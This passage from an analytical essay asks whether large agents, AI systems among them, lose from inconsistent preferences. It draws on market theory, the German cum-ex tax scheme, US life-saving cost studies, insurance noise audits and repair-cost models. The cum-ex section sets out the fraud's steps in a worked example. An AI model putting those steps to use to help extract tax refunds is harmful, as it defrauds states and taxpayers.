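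Goldstein and Bales both doubt that AI systems will become perfect maximisers of expected utility. Bales's main reason is that full immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth the effort, while Goldstein thinks that systems based on predicting the next word can't achieve it. If Goldstein is right, it matters more whether competition among other people would lead them to exploit these systems or would protect the systems from exploitation.

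### Whether markets protect inconsistent agents

An agent worth exploiting may attract several exploiters, who could undercut one another. Laibson gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. In a competitive market, they pay the same price as everyone else. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will save them, that farm has no competitors and can charge them $10 million.

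In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that competition protects many consumers whose preferences are inconsistent over time, including some who are wrong about what they will do in future. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer in their model makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with.

The reason is easiest to see if prices don't change. A trade at market prices exchanges goods for others of equal value, so however many trades a consumer makes, their goods are worth as much at the end as at the start. They can't have ended up with less of everything, because that would be worth less.

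In Laibson's example, a consumer has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. The consumer always gives each future day half the weight of the present day. On day 1, they therefore care equally about days 2 and 3, but on day 2 they care twice as much about day 2 as about day 3. They don't foresee this change.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
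| After one trade with a monopolist | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After two trades with a monopolist | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| After one trade in a competitive market | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| After two trades in a competitive market | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

On day 1, the consumer wants to even out their consumption across days 2 and 3. The monopolist offers to do this and keeps some of the goods as profit. On day 2, it sells back part of what it took from that day in exchange for consumption on day 3, and profits again. The consumer ends up with less on every day. In a competitive market, the consumer makes two similar trades at better prices and ends up where they started.

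Competition doesn't prevent waste, however. If the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, they end up with 3, 2 and 1 after trading in a competitive market. By their own standards on each of the three days, this is worse than what they started with, even though the total is still 6 and nobody has taken anything from them. This happens even if they foresee their change of mind, because on day 1 they can't stop themselves from trading on day 2.

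Laibson and Yariv's theorem assumes that preferences are time-separable, meaning roughly that what someone consumes on one day doesn't change how much they value consumption on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a different condition that also rules out money pumps. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour.

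The academic's problem is different because their preferences are cyclic at a single moment. If several deans competed to swap the contracts, they would probably bid the $20 fee down to the cost of the paperwork. The academic would still pay that cost at every swap, and might swap more often because each swap was cheaper.

A large agent may also have fewer suppliers to choose from. A household can buy apples from many shops, but a state that wants a submarine may find only one or two companies that can build it. The state is then more like the person who wants one farm's apples.

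Competition can be weak even among many sellers if buyers misjudge what they are buying. Laibson describes a model in which each buyer makes a random error about the value of each seller's product and buys whichever looks best. If the errors follow a bell curve, increasing the number of sellers from 10 to a million cuts their profit margin by only about two thirds. More sellers compete for each buyer, but each buyer also has more chances to greatly overrate one of them. If the errors are spread evenly within fixed limits, the same increase cuts the margin by a factor of 100,000.

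Competitors also don't necessarily gain by correcting a customer's mistake. Suppose a bank offers cheap accounts and makes its money from extra fees that some customers don't notice. If a rival explains the fees to those customers, they can keep the cheap account and avoid the fees, so the rival doesn't gain their business. Customers who never learn about the fees keep paying for everyone else's cheap accounts.

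Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, show that exploitation can take place through a market. They study people who observe one earlier buyer of a lottery and buy it if that person had a good experience. Such a person could easily buy a lottery with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $200, because nine out of ten earlier buyers would have won, even though the lottery loses $11 on average.

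Rubinstein and Spiegler prove that traders can exploit this rule by speculating in an asset with no intrinsic value. As long as its price rises, earlier buyers make money and new ones have a reason to join in. A 2006 working paper, *Money pumps in the market*, adds that the market limits how much exploiters can take from people who use the rule.

The two results are compatible because they concern different mistakes. The consumers in Laibson and Yariv's theorem know what the goods are but may not know what they will want later, whereas those in Rubinstein and Spiegler's model are wrong about the asset itself. Buying at the market price offers little protection if that price depends on other people making the same mistake. A large agent therefore can't rely on competition alone to protect it, particularly when it trades in things few people know how to value.

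### Cum-ex trading

For years, traders got several European states to refund the same tax more than once, even though states have far more resources than most exploiters and can make laws and imprison people. In the scheme, called cum-ex (Latin for "with" and "without"), traders sold shares with the right to a dividend and delivered them without it.

When a company pays a dividend, the state collects tax on it before the money reaches the shareholder. Some shareholders can then claim the tax back with a certificate from their bank. Suppose an investor owns shares worth €20 million that are about to pay a dividend of €1 million, and the tax rate is 25%. A simple version of the scheme works like this:

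1. Just before the dividend, a seller agrees to sell a buyer the same kind of shares for €20 million, including the dividend. The seller doesn't own any shares yet.
2. The company pays the dividend. The investor receives €750,000 and the state receives €250,000 in tax.
3. The shares are now worth €19 million. The seller buys them from the investor at that price and delivers them to the buyer, with €750,000 to compensate for the missing dividend.
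4. The buyer's bank treats the compensation as a real dividend and issues a second tax certificate. The investor and the buyer each claim a refund of €250,000.

The state has collected €250,000 and refunded €500,000. The seller has received €20 million and paid out €19.75 million, leaving €250,000 for the participants to share. If the investor then buys the shares back, the only change is that €250,000 has moved from the state to the traders, who can repeat the trade at the next dividend.

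The traders in this example extract 1.25% of the value of the shares. If it cost them €5 million to set up a fund, get legal advice and find willing banks, they would need to trade more than €400 million of shares to make a profit. The scheme would therefore be attractive in countries with large stock markets and pointless in countries with very small ones.

Agence Europe's *ESMA publishes results of its inquiry of ‘Cum/Ex’ tax optimisation practices* puts the tax that banks avoided at more than €55 billion over 15 years in 11 EU countries, an average of about €330 million per country per year. Germany estimated its losses at more than €5 billion, according to Reuters' *EU watchdog calls for tax data sharing powers to combat fraud* (2020). The German figure also includes cum-cum deals, in which a shareholder who can't claim a refund temporarily transfers the shares to someone who can, and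 the two split the money.

Germany took about ten years to close the loophole after its banking association warned the finance ministry in 2002. A change to the law in 2007 left out trades through foreign banks. The state stopped the scheme in 2012 by making the same institution responsible for withholding the tax and issuing the certificate. By contrast, most people in the arbitrage experiments had corrected their mistake within a few rounds.

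One reason for the delay is that a state can't change its behaviour as easily as a person can. The EU's financial markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, concluded that stopping these schemes depends mainly on changing tax law (ESMA, 2020). In the meantime, regulators can look for suspicious trades. In 2019 ESMA recommended automatic alerts when an unusually large share of a company's stock changes hands, and closer checks around dividend dates.

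Germany has also retaliated, though slowly. Colliander (2026), in *Fondchef får fängelse*, reports that Germany's highest criminal court in November 2026 upheld a sentence of three years and nine months for a former fund manager. He and others had claimed refunds of more than €460 million in tax that nobody had paid, but the state had paid out only a small fraction of it. n-tv's *Finanzgericht weist Cum-Ex-Klage der Warburg Bank ab* (2026) reports that a Hamburg court ruled that Warburg Bank must pay interest on evaded tax. Investigators have also looked at as many as 100 current and former Macquarie employees, according to Matussek (2026), in *Ex-Macquarie banker may dodge prison in tax scandal case*.

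The finance ministry is trying to recover more than €3 billion from cum-ex and cum-cum deals, according to n-tv's *Finanzministerium fordert Cum-Ex-Milliarden zurück* (2026). Few victims of exploitation could pursue their money for so long. But the prospect of punishment many years later evidently didn't deter the traders.

Germany could easily absorb the €5 billion loss, which is less than 1% of the tax it collects in a year. This supports the view that large agents can survive exploitation, but it is weaker evidence that their losses are small, because few other agents have €5 billion to lose.

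It is debatable whether incoherence caused this loss. The state lost money because it accepted certificates for tax that nobody had paid. It didn't have cyclic preferences, and it never wanted to refund the same tax twice. A state with perfectly coherent preferences would have lost the same amount if it had trusted the same certificates. On this view, cum-ex is ordinary fraud of the kind that Bales thinks coherence can't prevent. Arkes and colleagues make a similar point about financial markets. Stock returns vary with the weather, which may cost some investors money, but trading differently on sunny days doesn't necessarily violate a coherence rule.

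The case that the state's beliefs were incoherent is stronger. Its tax receipts implied payments of €250,000, but the certificates it accepted implied payments of €500,000, and it paid refunds based on the second figure. The contradiction would have been obvious to an official who held both sets of records. But the refund claims could go to different offices or different countries, and each could look valid on its own.

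## What inconsistent trade-offs cost when budgets and stakes are large

In the cum-ex scheme, traders collected what the state lost. But an agent whose offices value the same thing differently can lose just as much when nobody is trying to profit from the difference. It pays a high price in one place, refuses a low one in another, and gets less than its money could have bought.

### Two prices for a life

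Suppose an agent wants to save as many lives as possible and has $100 million. It splits the money equally between a programme that saves a life for every $1 million and one that saves a life for every $10 million. The first saves 50 people and the second saves 5. If the agent had given everything to the first programme, it would have saved 100 people instead of 55.

The agent's choices conflict because it pays $10 million to save a life through one programme while declining to save lives for $1 million each through the other. For every $10 million it moved to the cheaper programme, it would save ten lives and lose one.

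With $1 billion, the same split saves 550 people out of a possible 1,000. The agent still loses 45% of what it could have achieved, but the shortfall grows from 45 lives to 450. The agent values every life equally, so the loss by its own values is ten times larger (β is 1 and γ is 0).

If a share f of the budget goes to a programme that costs r times as much per life as the best one, the waste rate is

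$$s=f\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

The share of the budget wasted doesn't depend on the budget's size. With an equal split, the agent wastes 4.5% if one programme costs 10% more per life than the other, 25% if it costs twice as much, and just under 50% if it costs a thousand times as much.

Growth can also create this kind of waste. Suppose two agencies have $50 million each and each runs one of the programmes. Neither is inconsistent, because each pays a single price for a life. A government that takes over both and keeps their budgets unchanged pays two prices and saves 45 fewer people than it could. If a combined agent keeps spending as its parts did, it falls short of its best possible result by at least as much as the parts did in total, because it could do everything they could and also move money between them.

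### When cheap opportunities run out

As with the vaccines, each further life usually costs more to save than the last. Suppose that with x million dollars, the better programme saves 10√x people and the other saves √x. An equal split of $100 million then saves about 78 people, compared with about 100 for the best division. With $1 billion, it saves about 246, compared with 318. The equal split saves 23% fewer people than the best division in both cases, but the shortfall grows from 23 lives to 72, which is about three times as many for a budget ten times as large.

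The shortfall can even disappear if the cheaper programme runs out of people to help. In the table, costs are again constant at $1 million and $10 million per life, but the cheaper programme can use at most $200 million.

| Budget | Lives saved by an equal split | Most lives possible | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 55 | 100 | 45 |
| $200 million | 110 | 200 | 90 |
| $300 million | 165 | 210 | 45 |
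| $400 million | 220 | 220 | 0 |

At $400 million, half the budget covers everyone the cheaper programme can reach, and the agent has no better use for the other half. An agent's inconsistency can therefore stop doing harm once the agent is rich enough to fund every cheap opportunity. If a third programme could save a life for every $2 million, however, the agent with $400 million would again fall short, this time by 80 lives.

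### Life-saving programmes in the United States

The United States spends billions of dollars a year on preventing early deaths, and in the 1990s it seemed to have many cheap ways left to prevent more. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) gathered published cost estimates for 587 measures and compared their cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, but $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances.

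This range doesn't prove waste, because a country could decline the expensive measures. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham published a second study, on what the country was actually buying. Tengs (1997), in *Dying Too Soon*, a report for the think tank NCPA, explains that they had national figures for 185 of the measures and asked experts how widely each was used. The 185 measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved 1.23 million. The country was therefore losing 52% of the life-years it could have saved, or about 60,000 lives a year.

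Tengs and Graham found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely it was used. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per life-year but reached 80% of them. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year and were fully in force. By Tengs's figures, moving $45,000 a year from the phosphorus controls to screening would have covered the remaining newborns and saved 192 life-years. At $5.4 million per life-year, taking that money from the controls would have lost about three days of life.

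Heinzerling (2002) argues in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that the estimate of 60,000 lives is too high. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the government had never put 79 of those into effect. Yet Tengs said that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused, so it must have assumed that at least 59 of the 79 were at least partly in use. Money that was never spent on these measures could not have been moved to better ones. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, firms might have adopted some of them voluntarily. Heinzerling finds this implausible for such expensive measures.

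The list also contained duplicates. Controls on arsenic from glass plants appeared twice because one analyst had estimated their cost at $2.3 million per life-year and another at $51 million. Choosing the lower estimate would appear to save money without reducing actual spending.

These errors could account for a large part of the 52%. Heinzerling couldn't work out how much, because Tengs and Graham didn't publish which measures they counted as in use. But some of the missed opportunities don't depend on the disputed figures. For example, about a fifth of pregnant smokers received no advice to quit from their doctors, even though such advice saved more money than it cost.

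Heinzerling points out that more than half of the potential gain was in medicine, although people have often blamed the 60,000 deaths on regulators. Rearranging spending within the Environmental Protection Agency would have produced less than 2% of that gain. An agency can be fairly consistent in its own decisions even if the government as a whole is very inconsistent.

Different methods of valuing lives may be one cause. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 earlier studies of health, safety and environmental programmes, 24 of which put a dollar value on saving a life. Fifteen of those used the earnings the person would have lost. By that method, saving a retired person is worth almost nothing, so an office that uses it will reject programmes that another office would fund.

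### Whether different prices can be justified

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that anyone who avoids this kind of waste must act as if they had put a price on a life. His example comes from a psychology experiment about Robert, a fictional hospital administrator who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

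Yudkowsky imagines that Robert has $100 million to spend and a long list of options, such as a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save 3 lives and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that would save 100. To save as many lives as possible, Robert has to accept the options that cost less than some amount per life and reject those that cost more. If no single amount fits all his choices, he could have saved more people with the same money. He doesn't need to have that amount in mind when he chooses.

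This rule doesn't work for options that exceed the budget. An option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it. An administrator with $1 billion could, so a larger budget makes inconsistent prices per life harder to justify.

The argument doesn't require Robert to value everyone equally. He could value children more than old people and move money from a programme that saves eight old people to one that saves two children. But if he also moves money from a programme that saves two children to one that saves four old people, he ends up saving the same number of children and four fewer old people. Like the museum, he has lost something no matter how he weighs children against old people.

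Different prices are therefore wasteful only if they don't reflect a difference the agent cares about. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, notes that anyone who gives to one charity instead of another implicitly makes such judgements.

Fairness is one reason to pay different prices. Tengs and Graham counted life-years, which favours saving the young, and Heinzerling argues that this conflicts with treating people of all ages equally. They also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as only about an eighth of a year. Both choices make pollution controls look worse, because many cancers take decades to develop and mostly affect older people. The studies also left out the non-fatal illness and damage to nature that the controls prevent. A rule that costs $5 million per life-year may be worth the money with these benefits included.

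Rights could also justify a difference. A state might owe more protection to people whom a factory exposes to poison without their consent than to people who choose a risk. This would support a higher price for all risks imposed without consent, but not a price ten times higher at one factory than at another just like it.

Legal limits are different because they can excuse an agency without removing the loss. An environmental agency may have no power to pay for medical screening, and a factory's spending on filters isn't in any government budget. The agency isn't being inconsistent if it does the best it can within its powers. The newborns still go without screening, which the legislature could change by funding it directly.

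An apparent difference in price may also not be real. If two analysts' estimates for the same glass plants can differ by a factor of 22, a tenfold difference between two estimates may mean very little. An agent that moved its whole budget to whichever programme looked cheapest would often be responding to errors in the estimates.

### One insurer, many premiums

An organisation can also put several prices on the same thing by giving the same decision to different employees. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, call this chance variation "noise" and measure it with a "noise audit". Managers at two financial firms wrote realistic case files. About 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other then independently put a dollar value on the same cases. The noise index for each pair of employees is the difference between their two figures divided by the average, so assessments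 of $600 and $1,000 give an index of 50%.

Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average difference was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Practice doesn't seem to have helped, since the averages were 46% and 62% among employees with at least five years' experience.

Kahneman's 2021 book on noise describes an audit at an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference was 55% between underwriters who priced identical policies and 43% between adjusters who valued identical claims. Noise also occurs when large sums are at stake. In an interview in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that one such experiment used expensive cases, in which underwriters priced insurance against fraud for financial firms.

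Premiums that are too high don't offset premiums that are too low, even over thousands of policies, because both lose money. Kahneman's co-authors Sibony and Sunstein explain that an insurer loses business when its premiums are too high and loses money on claims when they are too low.

Suppose the right premium for a policy is $100,000, the insurer expects to pay out $90,000 on it, and a rival charges $105,000. If an underwriter quotes one customer $115,000, the customer goes to the rival and the insurer misses out on an expected profit of $10,000. If another underwriter quotes a similar customer $85,000, the customer accepts and the insurer expects to lose $5,000. The two quotes average $100,000, but the insurer expects to lose $5,000 on the two customers together, when it could have expected to earn $20,000 by quoting each of them $100,000.

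Customers make this worse by shopping around. Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, calls it a "winner's curse", because the business an insurer wins is likely to be the business it has underpriced. Lynch, in *Risky Business*, recalls a small car insurer that accidentally charged young men much less than its competitors. Young men bought many of its policies, and it lost millions before it could correct the price. That insurer made one consistent mistake, but customers can pick out the lowest of many inconsistent quotes in the same way.

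Kahneman and colleagues asked executives at one organisation what it would cost to value a case at $115,000 or $85,000 when the right figure was $100,000. Added up over a year's cases, their estimates came to billions of dollars. An executive at the insurance company put the annual cost of noise in underwriting in the hundreds of millions. Both totals depend on executives' judgement of what a typical error costs, and executives like them had badly underestimated how common such errors were. The noise percentages are much more reliable because they were measured directly.

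Kay objects that such decisions have no correct answers, because nobody knows the right premium for an unusual risk even after the policy has ended, and that different opinions help an industry learn. This is a good reason not to treat the average quote as the truth. But a firm can learn from differences only if it notices them, and these firms had never measured theirs. The quote a customer received also depended on who happened to be available, so the differences didn't test anyone's theory about the risk.

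A large firm is more exposed to inconsistent judgments than a small one. Even a firm with a single underwriter has some, because one person's judgments also vary. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two different days, their answers differed by 71% on average. If two underwriters share the cases equally, half of all pairs of cases go to different people, and with 50 underwriters, 98% do. Most of the extra noise from size therefore appears while the firm is still small. After that, if the noise percentage stays the same, the cost grows with the value of the cases the firm handles.

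### Losses that fall on other people

The insurer loses its own money, but many powerful agents mostly make decisions about things they don't own. Tengs reports that 139 government regulations cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years out of a possible 211,000. Firms and their customers usually pay for regulations, so an agency can waste far more than its own budget.

This can make the cost grow faster than wealth. Suppose an agent has $1 billion and its decisions also affect $1 billion that belongs to others. If it wastes 1% of both, the total loss is $20 million. Now suppose its wealth grows tenfold and the outside money it affects grows a hundredfold. At the same 1% rate, it wastes $100 million of its own money and $1 billion of other people's, 55 times as much in total. If the agent cares about everyone's losses equally, β is about 1.7. If it cares only about its own money,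 the loss it counts has grown only tenfold, and other people bear most of the total loss.

AI systems that decide consumer complaints are an example. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite complaints about American financial companies, each in 36 styles, such as that of an older or college-educated writer, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

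Some rewrites changed the facts. Two other AI models checked a sample and flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but decisions also varied among rewrites that neither flagged. Very little of the variation favoured particular groups, since how often customers got money differed by no more than half a percentage point between writing styles. At a million complaints a year, a rate of 2.6% to 6.3% would mean that 26,000 to 63,000 decisions could have gone the other way if the customer had written in another style.

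An agent's wealth does little to cushion losses like these. A $500 refund is trivial to a bank with billions of dollars, but a customer who is denied it may be unable to pay the rent. The agent may not learn of the loss, because rejecting a valid complaint costs it nothing.

### Losses that can't be recovered

An agent whose returns exceed its losses keeps growing only as long as it survives. Some decisions put it in an absorbing state, which *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes as one where its ability to act or recover falls to zero. An outsider may still be able to rescue it, as a government might rescue a bank.

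If the risk of entering such a state at decision t is ε<sub>t</sub>, the chance of surviving n decisions is

$$P(\text{survival})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, uses this formula to show that an agent will almost certainly fail eventually if its risk of failure per decision never falls below some fixed level above zero. With a risk of 1 in 100,000, an agent has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions, a 37% chance of surviving 100,000, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving a million. Because the formula doesn't include wealth, wealth helps only if the agent uses it to lower the risk, for example by keeping reserves that no single mistake can affect.

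Inconsistent trade-offs can raise this risk. Suppose one department of a company spends $10 million a year to remove a one-in-a-million annual chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. Another department declines to spend $1 million a year to remove a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of the same disaster. The first department acts as if the company's survival were worth at least $10 trillion, and the second as if it were worth less than $1 billion.

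The company has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. If it removed the larger risk and accepted the smaller one, it would save $9 million a year and raise that chance to 99.99%. The richer the company is, the more it loses in the disaster, including all its later earnings. Unlike the agent that split its budget between two programmes, it can't correct the mistake the following year.

A decision can also be irreversible without destroying the agent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that gives bad advice, which the user can ignore, with an AI agent that acts on its own mistake. An early action that can't be undone limits every later correction, so the loss includes everything that follows from it, and an estimate based only on the money at stake in the first decision would be too low. The loss may also be irreversible only for someone else. If a hospital spends its budget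 badly, patients it could have saved may die, even though the hospital gets a new budget the next year.

An agent that makes many decisions won't necessarily ruin itself, because its risk per decision can fall as it learns. But most ways of learning involve making mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all theories of machine learning assume an agent can make up for any error later, whereas a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

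Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's even when some errors are irreversible, and that it needs help less and less often. One assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. A system whose decisions change with the wording of a complaint may not satisfy that assumption.

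## When it pays an agent to remove its inconsistencies

An agent that discovers an inconsistency can try to remove it. An insurer can train its underwriters to price policies the same way, and a government can make all its agencies use one price for a life. This takes money and effort, however, so an agent sometimes does better to leave the inconsistency in place.

### The repair threshold

Suppose an agent can remove an inconsistency for good by paying a one-off cost K. It turns over V a year in the decisions that the inconsistency affects and wastes a share s of that, so the repair saves sV a year. At an interest rate of r, a permanent saving of that size is worth sV/r today. The repair therefore pays if

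$$\frac{sV}{r}>K$$

If the repair costs $1 million, the waste rate is 0.1% and the interest rate is 5%, the repair is worthwhile only for an agent that turns over more than $50 million a year. An agent that turns over $10 million would save only $10,000 a year, worth $200,000 today, so it should leave the inconsistency alone. An agent that turns over $1 billion would get its money back within a year.

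Below the threshold, the agent's loss grows in proportion to its turnover, but above it the agent pays $1 million once for the repair, equivalent to $50,000 a year, however large it becomes. If repair costs are fixed, large agents should therefore be more coherent than small ones. This may explain why ordinary people stay inconsistent. At a waste rate of 1%, the households in the American supermarket records lost about $26 a year on food. Avoiding that loss forever is worth about $500, which would not pay for many hours of careful planning.

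The threshold is lower for an agent that expects to grow. If its turnover rises by 3% a year, the savings rise too, and the repair pays for itself once turnover reaches $20 million. The threshold is higher if the repair wears off. If trained staff leave and a fifth of the benefit disappears each year, the agent needs a turnover of $250 million.

An agent also has less reason to remove its inconsistencies if other people bear most of the loss. If it bears only a tenth of the loss and cares only about its own money, its threshold rises from $50 million to $500 million. A regulator whose rules waste other people's money may never save enough of its own to cover the cost of fixing them.

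The agent also has to know about the loss. At one firm in the noise audits, executives underestimated the differences between employees' valuations by a factor of about five. If the loss grows with the square of the difference, they would underestimate the savings from a repair by a factor of about 25. They would then wait until turnover reached about $1.25 billion before paying for a repair that was worth making at $50 million.

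### When there are too many pairs to check

Removing inconsistencies may also take more work as an agent grows. A large organisation has more contracts, policies and promises than a small one, and each could conflict with any of the others. Checking every pair of n commitments takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten commitments and 4,950 for a hundred.

Suppose each commitment is worth $1,000 and loses 1% of its value a year through conflicts with other commitments. The commitments change often, so the agent has to repeat the checks every year, and each check costs 10 cents. The table shows what the agent would gain and pay.

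| Commitments | Yearly saving | Yearly cost of checking every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $495 |
| 200 | $2,000 | $1,990 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $49,950 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | about $5 million |

Full checking pays only up to about 200 commitments. For commitments of value v and checks that cost c each, the limit is

$$n\approx\frac{2vs}{c}$$

The limit rises in proportion to the value of each commitment, so it matters whether the agent grows by making larger commitments or more of them. If it still has 200 commitments but each is now worth $1 million, full checking costs the same $1,990 and saves $2 million. If it instead adds commitments worth $1,000 each, full checking soon costs more than it saves. Cheaper checks also raise the limit. At a ten-thousandth of a cent per check, an agent could compare 20 million commitments before the cost exceeded the savings.

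These figures assume the agent loses 1% of each commitment's value, however many commitments it has. But a new commitment can conflict with every existing one, so the percentage may rise as the agent takes on more. With 200 commitments, the loss is about 10 cents per pair. If the loss per pair stayed the same, an agent with 2,000 commitments would lose 10% of their value, and checking every pair would still just break even. The loss per pair can't stay the same indefinitely, because at 20,000 commitments the agent would be losing everything it had at stake.

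People have a similar problem with their beliefs. Arkes and colleagues consider someone who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. These 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs. Checking every pair at one second each would take about 156 eight-hour days, and by then many of the beliefs would have changed. Arkes and colleagues add that checking only the relevant pairs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the person first has to work out which beliefs are relevant.

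Organisations can often do that by filing. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 commitments into 100 files of 100, one for each supplier, and checks only the pairs within each file. That takes 495,000 checks instead of about 50 million and costs $49,500. The company saves money if at least half of the $100,000 loss comes from conflicts within files. But it will miss conflicts between files, which can be expensive, as they were in the cum-ex scheme.

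A common standard can make comparing pairs unnecessary. The 185 American life-saving measures form 17,020 pairs, but a government that had set a price for a year of life would need only 185 comparisons, one between each measure and that price. The resulting choices can't conflict with one another as long as the government uses the same cost estimates throughout. The difficult part is agreeing on the price and getting good enough estimates.

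### Conflicts that no pair reveals

A set of commitments can be inconsistent even if every pair in it is consistent. Suppose three departments each plan to spend $40 million from a shared budget of $100 million. Any two plans fit the budget at $80 million, but all three total $120 million.

The departments could discover this by adding up their plans. Other conflicts are much harder to find. Suppose a company has made many promises of the form "we will open the Leeds office, or close the Paris office, or keep our old supplier". It can keep them all only if some set of yes-or-no decisions satisfies every promise. For 100 decisions there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second could take 40 trillion years to check them.

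Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. It is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also solve a huge range of other problems quickly. Nobody has found one. Many researchers went further and assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of decisions, but in October 2026 AI systems proved this assumption false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm from OpenAI takes a time that grows with the number of decisions n roughly as

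$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

OpenAI's algorithm doesn't reduce the computation such checks take in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculates that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> decisions and promises. No computer could store a problem of that size.

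Probabilistic beliefs raise the same difficulty. Arkes and colleagues point out that computing what a network of such beliefs implies is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, and that even approximating the answer with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

### Repairing only what matters most

These results are about methods that work in every case, but an agent that wants to save money doesn't need such a method. Programs called SAT solvers often solve real problems with many thousands of decisions, because such problems usually have a structure that lets the program rule out many combinations at once. The solvers fail on some much smaller problems, but an agent can leave those unsolved.

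The company can also concentrate on its largest commitments. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 commitments account for half of the $10 million total value. If these also lose 1% of their value a year, mostly through conflicts with one another, the company can save nearly $50,000 a year by spending $1,990 to check them. Thousands of commitments would remain unchecked, but the company would have removed almost half of its loss for a tiny fraction of the $5 million a full check costs.

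A large agent that can repair its inconsistencies one at a time should continue until the next repair costs more than it saves. It may then have more inconsistencies than a small agent but lose a smaller share of its turnover to them. If it instead had to choose between perfect coherence and no repair, rising costs could make it give up on repair.

### Whether the agent has a reason to change

The repair formula assumes that the agent counts its losses as losses, which some incoherent agents may not do. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It may pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1. It has lost a dollar, but in each trade it considered what it got as good as what it gave up.

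The agent considers $1 and $2 each as good as an apple, so it should be indifferent between them. If the same holds for larger sums, it should be indifferent between any two amounts of money, and between any two things it would exchange for money. Such an agent would have no reason to become either more or less coherent.

Real agents don't seem to be like this. Someone who gives inconsistent prices for apples still prefers $2 to $1 when they see them side by side. If the dean offered a direct choice, the academic would also prefer keeping the professorship and the $60 to making all three trades. This gives them a reason to change something, but it doesn't settle which of the three preferences to drop, and they wanted to make each trade.

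An agent has the clearest reason to remove an inconsistency when the inconsistency concerns the means to a goal. The agent that split its budget between two life-saving programmes could save more people by moving its money, which was better by the standard it already used. The academic has no such standard for choosing between title and pay. An agent like that partly replaces its goals with new ones when it removes the inconsistency, and the savings in the formula may not measure what it cares about.

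Bales describes a version of this problem for an AI system that trains its successor. Suppose the original system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and trains a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor has no cycle, so nobody can money-pump it that way. But it will pay to exchange C for A, which is worse by the original system's preferences.

We can compare this cost with the cost of being exploitable. Suppose the original system would pay up to $300 to move from B to A, $300 to move from C to B and $200 to move from A to C. An exploiter charging these amounts would take $800 per cycle. If the successor drops the weakest preference, C over A, it gives up something worth $200 to the original system whenever it chooses A over C, plus anything it pays for the exchange. If the exchange is free, the repair is worthwhile when the exploiter would complete more than one cycle for every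 four such choices. If no exploiter ever appears, the original system is better off keeping its cycle.

Bales assumes here that the original system cares about what happens regardless of who brings it about. If it cares only about its own choices, it has no objection to a successor that chooses differently.

### What else repair can cost

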